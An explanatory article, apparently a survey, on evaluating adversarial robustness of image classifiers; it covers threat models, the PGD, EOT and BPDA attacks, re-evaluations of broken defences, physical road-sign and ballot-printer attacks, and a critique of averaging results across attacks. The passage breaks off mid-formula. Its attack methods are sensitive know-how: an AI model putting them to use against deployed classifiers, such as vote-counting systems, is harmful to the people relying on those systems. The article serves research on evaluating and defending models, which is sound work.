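# Evaluation errors in adversarial robustness papers: undefined threat models, unspecified transformation spaces and attacks that depend on manual trial and error

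## What a claim of robustness must state

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the usual illustration, a classifier, which is a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the pixel values very slightly, and the classifier gives a different label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses this example to stress that the two pictures may look identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for ones that increased the network's error. They also noticed that a change computed for one network could fool another trained on different images.

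A defence is a model, or an addition to one, proposed as resistant to adversarial examples. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of how well language models can break defences, that most defences follow one of a few plans. Some train the classifier on adversarial examples, some add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and some "purify" the input before the classifier receives it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that later work quickly shows most defence papers to be incorrect. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that robustness to small image changes was still largely unsolved and that many evaluations lacked rigour.

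Robustness is hard to measure, and papers often omit information a reader needs to check the measurement: who the attacker is, which changes the attacker may make, or how the attack was run. These omissions also matter outside academic publishing. The European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) infers that a certificate based on a flawed test may be worth nothing.

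In the conference talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner contrasted the broad definition above with a narrower one, which defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input within a small distance of a natural input. They called the broad definition correct but hard to formalise. They considered the narrow one incomplete, though easy to formalise. Nearly all the mathematics in the field uses the narrow definition.

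### The worst case and what an attack measures

The perturbation set is the collection of all altered versions of an input that the attacker may submit. For images, the most common choice is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most a budget $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. An $\ell_2$ budget instead limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, so the attacker may make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

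With a perturbation set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ for each input $x$, the worst-case loss of a model $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the data come from, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The formula takes the highest loss that any allowed alteration of each image can cause, then averages these losses over images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adjusted the model's weights to make this average small, a procedure known as adversarial training.

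Papers more often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. There are too many possible changes to try them all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for the usual $\ell_p$ balls, such as $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, even when the network has a single layer.

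Researchers test robustness by running attacks, each of which tries only some of the changes to an image that the threat model allows. If an attack finds a change that fools the model, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, a different attack may still succeed. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose 60% of test images survive attack A and 10% survive attack B. Robust accuracy is then at most 10%, and it is lower if A fools the model on any of the images that survive B.

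A certified defence includes a mathematical proof that no allowed change to specific inputs can fool the model. This gives a lower bound on robustness, though often one far below the likely true value. Random testing cannot replace attacks or proofs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

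Croce and colleagues keep a public ranking of models, all tested with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking at a budget of 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of images under attack (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The second figure, too, is an upper bound. It is also an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds that such an average gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, some of which may fail at a much smaller budget.

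### The threat model

None of these numbers means anything until the authors specify the perturbation set, which is only one part of the threat model they must state. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which the authors claim that a defence holds.

An attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). This difference can determine whether an attack matters. For example, a malware writer gains when a detector labels a malicious program harmless, but gains nothing when it labels a harmless program malicious.

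The terms for what an attacker knows are the least precise. "White-box" means that the attacker knows the model and its weights, and "black-box" means that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but authors have used both terms loosely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) instead lists what an attacker might or might not have: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness the model uses at test time (its actual values or only their distribution), and query access that returns either full scores or only the top label.

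The attacker's capabilities consist mostly of the perturbation set. Some limit is necessary, since an attacker without one could flip bits in the model's memory or replace the image altogether. The limit need not restrict the attacker to small changes. A malware author, for example, may rewrite a program to any extent as long as it still does its harm. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

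Carlini and colleagues argue that even research with no real attacker in view needs a threat model, because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, they say, a defence proposal is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. Suppose a paper claims only that its classifier "resists adversarial examples". A critic greys out an image of a panda until nothing of the panda is left, and the classifier fails. Taken literally, the claim is trivially false, because every classifier fails that test. If the authors reply that they never meant changes so large, they have added a limit after seeing the counterexample. They can do the same with each new counterexample, so no experiment can contradict the claim.

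A claim of robustness must state its threat model even when convention suggests most of it. A reader who sees CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255 will guess most of the rest, but not what the attacker knows, and two readers may guess differently. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) makes the same point about comparison, since two defences without threat models may each have been tested against a different unstated adversary.

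Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ distortion of at most 0.031, when the attacker has full white-box access. (The figure 0.031 is about 8/256, almost exactly the customary budget.) Anyone who doubts this claim knows how to refute it, by producing altered images within 0.031 of the originals that push accuracy below 90%. Critics must also keep to the stated threat model. If a paper claims robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of size 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

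Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For a defence, this means that the attacker knows the whole method except, at most, a small secret, such as a key or fresh random draws, which must meet conditions of its own.

### How the standard attacks work

Three techniques recur in almost every re-evaluation of a defence. The basic one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It grew out of the single-step attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point $x_0$ in the perturbation set and repeats

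$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i}L(f(x_i),y)\big)\Big).$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_{x_i}L$ at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack uses only this sign and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}$ then moves any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For example, suppose the attack starts from the original image, where a pixel has a value of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

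PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The networks they tested had gradients that give an attack a useful direction. Many defences appear strong because their gradients do not, and the other two techniques are designed to repair those gradients.

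Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Suppose a defence rotates or resizes each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one rotation can be useless for the next. EOT therefore aims at the average loss over the distribution $T$ of transformations, and estimates its gradient from samples:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)),y\big),\qquad t_j\sim T.$$

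At every step, the attacker draws $n$ transformations from $T$, applies each to the current image, computes a gradient through both the transformation and the classifier, averages the gradients and takes an ordinary PGD step. The method was first used to make adversarial objects that work in the physical world. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) averaged over simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. They also found that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Both the attack and its difficulty depend on $T$, so someone who does not know $T$ has to guess which transformations to sample.

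Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced it for defences of the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans up the image, for example by compressing it, before the classifier $f$ receives it. Compression involves rounding, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Yet the cleaned image looks much like the original: $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker exploits this by running the real $g$ on the forward pass, when the model computes its output, and pretending on the backward pass, when the attacker computes the gradient, that $g$ did nothing:

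$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Where $g(x)$ does not resemble $x$, the attacker has to find another smooth function that approximates $g$. This substitute makes the gradients slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations, but the errors matter little over many iterations. The attacker must use the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

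If a step is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two methods. Neither is automatic, because a person must decide what to average over and which smooth function to substitute.

### Who makes the decisions in an attack

That human part differs a good deal between attacks, and the word "manual" covers very different situations.

AutoAttack is the leading example of a fixed attack, which has no settings to tune and runs unchanged on any model. Surviving a fixed attack is limited evidence of robustness, because a defence can be changed to defeat the attack without making the model more robust. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) compares this to taking a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and shifting by 14 instead. The old decryption program fails, but the cipher is just as weak. Croce and colleagues exclude certain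 defences from their ranking, including those with zero gradients and those that use randomness, because no standard attack is reliable against them.

Other attacks are adaptive, meaning that someone studies how a particular defence works and designs an attack for it. The code then runs on every test image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, maintain that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks. They released their own attacks as code once they had designed them.

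Finally, a person may work out each adversarial input by hand, through trial and error. This was rare with image classifiers, where optimisation easily outperformed people. Rando and colleagues observe that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, because text cannot be changed in small continuous steps and "harmful output" has no agreed formula to maximise.

An attack is mechanical if it is specified so fully that it runs from start to finish without human decisions. AutoAttack is mechanical, and so is an adaptive attack once its code is complete, but an expert's trial and error on each input is not. Checking the result is mechanical for both kinds of attack, provided success is clearly defined. *AutoAdvExBench* points out that anyone given a folder of altered images can verify a break by computing the model's accuracy on them. A handmade adversarial example is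 therefore valid as a refutation. Failed manual attacks are much weaker as support for a defence, because the outcome depends on who tried, for how long and with what ideas, and a reader cannot repeat the attempt.

With these terms the omissions that matter here can be stated exactly.

- **No threat model.** The authors do not say what the attacker wants, knows or may do. A reader cannot tell which experiment would refute the claim.
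- **No stated transformation space.** The transformation space is the full set of transformations, with their parameter ranges and probabilities, that an attacker or a defence may apply. "Random rotations" does not specify one; "rotations drawn uniformly between −30 and 30 degrees" does. Without it a reader can neither search the attacker's options nor run EOT against the defence's randomness.
- **No mechanical attack.** The evaluation depends on human choices that the authors did not write down. A reader cannot reproduce the figure or apply the same attack to a modified defence.

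A paper can commit any one of these without the others. It can also avoid all of them and still be wrong.

### The ICLR 2018 defences and the 2019 checklist

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defences in 2018, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. In the field's best-known re-evaluation, Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine, each under its own threat model. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The table compares some of the original figures with theirs.

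| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Strongest input transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the gradient vanishes. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace the abrupt steps with gradual ramps on the backward pass. Accuracy under this attack was 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, so the encoding had made the model worse. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, which uses a generative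 model to clean each image.

The random-resizing defence scales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows some 12,500 combinations. The paper that proposed it tested against an attacker who prepared for a small, fixed set of these combinations, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". EOT made such an attack possible by sampling a few combinations at each step. The re-evaluators could sample them only because the paper specified the complete transformation space, which is why they found the error so quickly.

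Most of these papers, then, stated what they were claiming but tested it with attacks that were too weak. The closest any came to an unstated assumption was with image quilting, one of the input transformations, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones. Its developers told the re-evaluators privately that it might hold up better against an attacker who lacked full information about the quilting process. That is a different threat model, and readers could not have assessed robustness under it from the published result.

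Even a well-specified defence takes a lot of work to check when its code is missing. Complete source code was available for four of the nine, and Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating the rebuilt versions. Published code does not always run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code but could run the implementations from only 46 of them. The failures were mostly due to outdated software libraries and missing instructions. They add that this does not make the other papers wrong.

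*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, released in February 2019 as a document open to revision, contains a checklist that draws on the experience of 2018. The checklist's top category covers common severe flaws, which can invalidate a robustness claim entirely. To avoid them, authors must state a precise threat model, with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. If they justify the defence on security grounds, the threat model must resemble some real adversary. If the defence is randomised and the claim concerns the worst case, the threat model must capture the perturbation space. Authors should also justify any $\ell_p$ budget rather than copy it from an earlier paper.

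The checklist is less strict about the attack itself. Its severe category includes describing the attacks with all their settings, running adaptive attacks, releasing the defence's code and model, and performing basic sanity tests. Releasing the code of a new attack appears only among the special cases, two categories down. An evaluation could therefore meet every severe item even if readers had to rebuild its attack from a description. Carlini and colleagues also warn against using the list as a pass mark, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences then known, did not.

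## The stop sign example and the small-perturbation rule

Papers on adversarial examples often begin with an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that no human notices. A self-driving car's classifier misclassifies the sign, and the car drives through the junction. The implied threat model is an attacker who wants a crash and can reach the sign, but may make only tiny changes to it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether anyone who wanted a crash would keep to such tiny changes.

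An attacker could cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (Modern Descartes blog, 2018) suggested dangling a fake tree branch in front of it. Knocking the sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens to real signs. Even the best-known physical demonstration of an adversarial attack on a stop sign used stickers that any passer-by could see.

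If an attacker knocks a stop sign into the grass, the classifier makes no error, because no stop sign is in view, so even a perfectly robust classifier would not prevent this attack. The car's designers must provide some other way to cope anyway, since wind blows signs over and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Carlini and colleagues listed the road-sign attack in their 2019 guide as a reason to study defences, but added in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

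### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by whether they choose the input they start from and by what the finished input must preserve.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
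| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Walking past a face-recognition camera and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will put up with cropping or a re-filmed television screen. Guards checking for people on a banned list do not know every face on it, but they would stop someone in an obvious mask. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

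For the first row, the researchers looked for a real product or service whose attacker had to make an undetectable change, and found none. Subtle attacks often had an advantage, because they are easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one. Other examples in the literature had the same weakness. For instance, a driver who wants to escape a camera fine gains little from a number plate that software misreads, since a person may then review the picture. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would prevent both the software and the reviewer from reading the plate.

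Even so, well over fifty papers followed what Gilmer and colleagues called the standard rules, under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it only within an $\ell_p$ limit. New papers still use this limit, including *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026).

### Pixel distance and human sight

The standard rules come closest to the indistinguishable class, and people cannot see a small enough $\ell_p$ change. But people also miss many large ones. If a picture with a sharp edge between a black area and a white one is shifted sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone would notice, but pixels along the edge change from 0 to 255. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is then 255/255, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues used this example and noted that, for most images, a one-pixel shift is a large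 change in any $\ell_p$ norm.

A bigger budget does not help, because an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 255/255 would admit every possible picture along with the shifted one. Even at one fixed distance from a photograph, some images look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the norm ball as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to check, and no pixel norm measures either.

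Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues built for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken that model within its stated $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the budget and required only that the digit stay readable. One attack could change any pixel outside the digit and its immediate surroundings, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the weights or training data and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

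Both attacks fall outside the defence's stated budget, but anyone relying on it to recognise altered digits would have had no protection against changes made with a pen. A larger budget could not have solved the problem, because the images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals that an $\ell_p$ ball wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

### Overstated robustness and lost accuracy

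Even under the standard rules, many published figures were wrong. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that three re-evaluation papers had found to be weaker than first reported, including the broken ICLR 2018 defences. These errors came from weak attacks, so a more realistic threat model would not have corrected them.

They also described a warning sign they called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them and act like one who does not. If a paper reports higher accuracy under white-box attack than under black-box attack, its white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples that exist. Readers can check for this only if the paper states what each attacker knows.

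Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. They cited eleven papers whose defences made this attack easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary test images. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a section of his own, arguing that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He concluded that researchers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. In an example he cited, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

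Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this trade-off into a simple formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack fools the normal model, the robust model does no worse on attacks than on ordinary inputs, and all mistakes cost the same. The two models then break even when

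$$z = A\,p.$$

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

Actual losses can be much larger. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compares the same network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary images was 82.60% with it and 93.07% without. By the formula, the robust model is then better only if attacks exceed about 11% of inputs. That threshold is too low, because PGD reduced the robust model's accuracy to 51.59% and the normal model's to 2.25%. Using these attack results instead of the formula's assumptions raises the break-even point to about 17.5%. The break-even point falls if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest borrower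 may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it out of reach.

### The defence of the small-perturbation rule

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, conceded that the $\ell_p$ threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats well. They defended it partly because it is well defined, so researchers can measure progress against it. They also argued that although robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, a model without the first will "almost certainly" lack the second. Rando and colleagues put this more formally, calling $\ell_p$ robustness a necessary but not sufficient condition.

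The second argument is sound when the realistic attacker can do everything the $\ell_p$ attacker can. Let $\mathcal{S}_{\text{small}}(x)$ be the set of inputs reachable from $x$ by small pixel changes, and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{real}}(x)$ the set of inputs the real attacker may submit. If both attackers have the same knowledge and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{small}}(x)\subseteq\mathcal{S}_{\text{real}}(x)$, any small change that fools the model is also available to the real attacker, so robust accuracy over $\mathcal{S}_{\text{real}}(x)$ cannot be higher than over $\mathcal{S}_{\text{small}}(x)$. For example, the boxing pirate may crop the film and may also change each pixel by 8/255.

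Outside the laboratory, an attacker may not know the model, or may be unable to set exact pixel values through a printer and a camera. An error by the model may also do no harm to the system around it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested some of these conditions on road signs in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried three published attacks, designed to hide signs from a detector, on four commercial car models. They built each attack on two publicly available detectors because the cars' own software was secret, and tested each car with stop signs, 25 mph signs or both, depending on which it could read. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

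Both successful attacks targeted stop sign recognition on the same car, and both worked every time. One was a version of the sticker attack that had helped make the stop sign example famous. Some cars on the road are therefore vulnerable, but success against research models is a poor predictor of which ones.

The researchers traced part of the gap to memory. After seeing a sign for just one second, three of the four cars still remembered it 60 seconds after it had disappeared from view, and forgot it only when they drove past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the detector only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks dropped from the reported values of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.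 Memory cannot explain the whole gap, because all six attacks also failed on the one car that did not remember signs, and the car on which two of them succeeded did remember signs.

The experiment shows that "almost certainly" is too strong for a deployed system whose attacker has no access to the model. The claim is much more likely to hold for a model on its own, facing an attacker with full knowledge of it. The experiment used visible patches, so it does not directly test small pixel changes.

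The argument about measuring progress is also weaker than its supporters had hoped. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy treated $\ell_p$ robustness as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. In practice, the best solutions involved training directly on the $\ell_p$ measure and did not seem to carry over to other problems.

### Threat models for deployed systems

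Recent work disagrees most about what the attacker knows. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because companies guard their models' parameters. It rates transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a substitute model, as the most realistic. Raff and colleagues likewise rate white-box evasion as impractical against an average company and evasion with less knowledge as realistic. These ratings are their own judgement, and one of their cases is an exception. The antivirus firm Cylance distributed its detector to customers, so outsiders could reverse-engineer it. They found text that the detector associated with trusted programs, and adding that text to malicious files made them pass as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies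 in that case.

The term "black-box" needs to be defined just as carefully. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker could query the model, what each reply contained, and how much useful data the attacker already had. Some papers had claimed to beat earlier attacks that worked with less information. One such claim no longer held when Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same resources.

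Eykholt and colleagues object that researchers let attackers query a model as often as they like, although a company can monitor its service. They added a detector that looks for runs of similar queries. Against the adversarially trained model, a black-box attack succeeded in 13 of 100 trials before the detector caught it. An attacker who mixed in enough harmless queries could almost always avoid detection, but this took many more queries. They also ran PGD against the detector, but that result is less informative because an attacker who has the weights can prepare the image on another computer and send it once. They also cite a study of a deployed phishing detector, in which the few evasive pages used blurring, cropping and misspelling instead of any published attack.

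*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, March 2026) is a better candidate for the empty row in the table. Its attacker compromises a ballot printer and adds faint noise to one candidate's blank bubbles, so that a classifier counts them as filled. White-box access is plausible here because American voting-equipment standards forbid manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary. Voters must not notice the noise, but they never see a clean copy beside their own ballot, so the noise only has to look innocent. The altered ballot is therefore a non-suspicious input in Gilmer and colleagues' terms.

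In the election model, suppose one candidate has 50% of the vote, the rival has 48%, and 2% of voters leave the race blank. If the classifier misreads every altered bubble and officials discard ballots with two marks, tampering with just under 4% of ballots erases the lead on average. Kamal and colleagues also printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples made for four classifiers, none of them used in American elections. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks were the most effective on screen, but the most effective on paper were $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$, depending on the model. An evaluation that used only the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget would therefore have missed the strongest printed attack.

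### Precise and realistic threat models

A threat model is precise if it specifies which inputs and knowledge the attacker may use, and realistic if some actual attacker would face roughly those limits. Certified defences offer the clearest case of a threat model that is precise but not realistic. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an $\ell_p$ certificate is unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. It also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same throughout the $\ell_p$ ball around the input, so it can protect a wrong answer if the input was already adversarial.

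An attack in a real setting can still assume an unrealistic attacker. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attack assumed that a nurse or doctor had white-box access to the detector and knew all or much of the access log. They calculated that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140 requests a week, out of more than 82,000.

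Work on language models often has the opposite fault of setting no limit on the attacker. Rando and colleagues explain that a pixel budget made some sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A harmful reply is unwanted whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. That is closer to what real users can do, but without an agreed limit it is harder to compare two defences. They recommend that authors state whether they are studying a real security problem or a well-defined scientific one, so that readers know which standard to apply. A paper that opens with the stop sign and then reports accuracy at 8/255 makes a claim that others can refute, but a carmaker would learn little from the result whether or not it held up.

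## DEEPSEC and the averaging of different attackers

Ranking defences against one another requires a single threat model that applies to all of them. DEEPSEC, a software platform for running many attacks against many defences, instead combined results from several threat models into one score. Ling, Ji and colleagues presented *DEEPSEC* (2019) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The project's home page, Zhejiang University's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

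Ling and colleagues trained an undefended model on each dataset, ran the attacks on it and saved the altered images. They then built a defended model for each defence and tested it on the saved images. They used each defence's average accuracy over all the attacks as its security score.

DEEPSEC concluded that most defences that try to classify every input resisted some attacks, that none of these resisted all of them, and that defences that retrain the model usually did better than the rest. It described the defences overall as "more or less" effective. Naive adversarial training (NAT) had the highest average on CIFAR-10, though it is a simpler and weaker method than the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

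In February 2019, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, posted objections to DEEPSEC on its public code page, and the DEEPSEC team replied there. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) collected the objections that May, and Carlini presented a poster version at the same conference as DEEPSEC.

### What the average measures

If three attacks leave a model with 90%, 80% and 10% accuracy, the mean is 60%. But an attacker who can choose among them will use the third and leave the model with at most 10%. The mean is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the three at random and keeps using it even when another works better.

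DEEPSEC's average corresponded to an even stranger attacker, because the attacks had different perturbation sets. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after making two random choices. The attacker first picks a threat model, with a 50% chance of an $\ell_\infty$ limit, 45% of an $\ell_2$ limit and 5% of an $\ell_0$ limit, which restricts how many pixels may change. The attacker then picks one of the platform's attacks of that kind.

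In a plain mean, such odds depend only on how many tests of each kind the evaluators happened to include. If they added a fourth attack to the example above and it left 90% accuracy, the mean would rise from 60% to 67.5%, although the model had not changed. The lowest figure would still be 10%, because adding attacks can lower a worst-case figure but never raise it.

In the discussion of *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), Ling and colleagues agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but also defended a "statistical" view. They wrote that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is secure against every attack. Carlini answered that worst-case accuracy already allows such comparisons. Mądry and colleagues' model keeps far more of its accuracy under attack than PixelDefend does at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget,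 though neither is perfectly secure.

An average over attacks could be useful to someone who knew how often real attackers used each one and expected them not to switch. DEEPSEC's weights were not based on such data. Ling and colleagues made a stronger point when they replied that Mądry and colleagues' model is more secure only within its stated budget. That is a reason to report results separately for each threat model.

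### The worst attack for each image

Even the lowest accuracy under any single attack can be too high an estimate of the model's robustness, because different attacks may fool the model on different images. The table below shows one way the three attacks in the example could produce their figures on ten images.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Correct under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
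| 1–7 | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 8–9 | correct | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | correct | correct | no |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **80%** | **10%** | **0%** |

Attack C fails only on image 10, where attack A succeeds. An attacker with a copy of the model can try all three attacks on each image, check the results and submit whichever version works. The model then gets every image wrong.

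In general, let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $k$, and 0 if it does not. With $n$ images and $K$ attacks,

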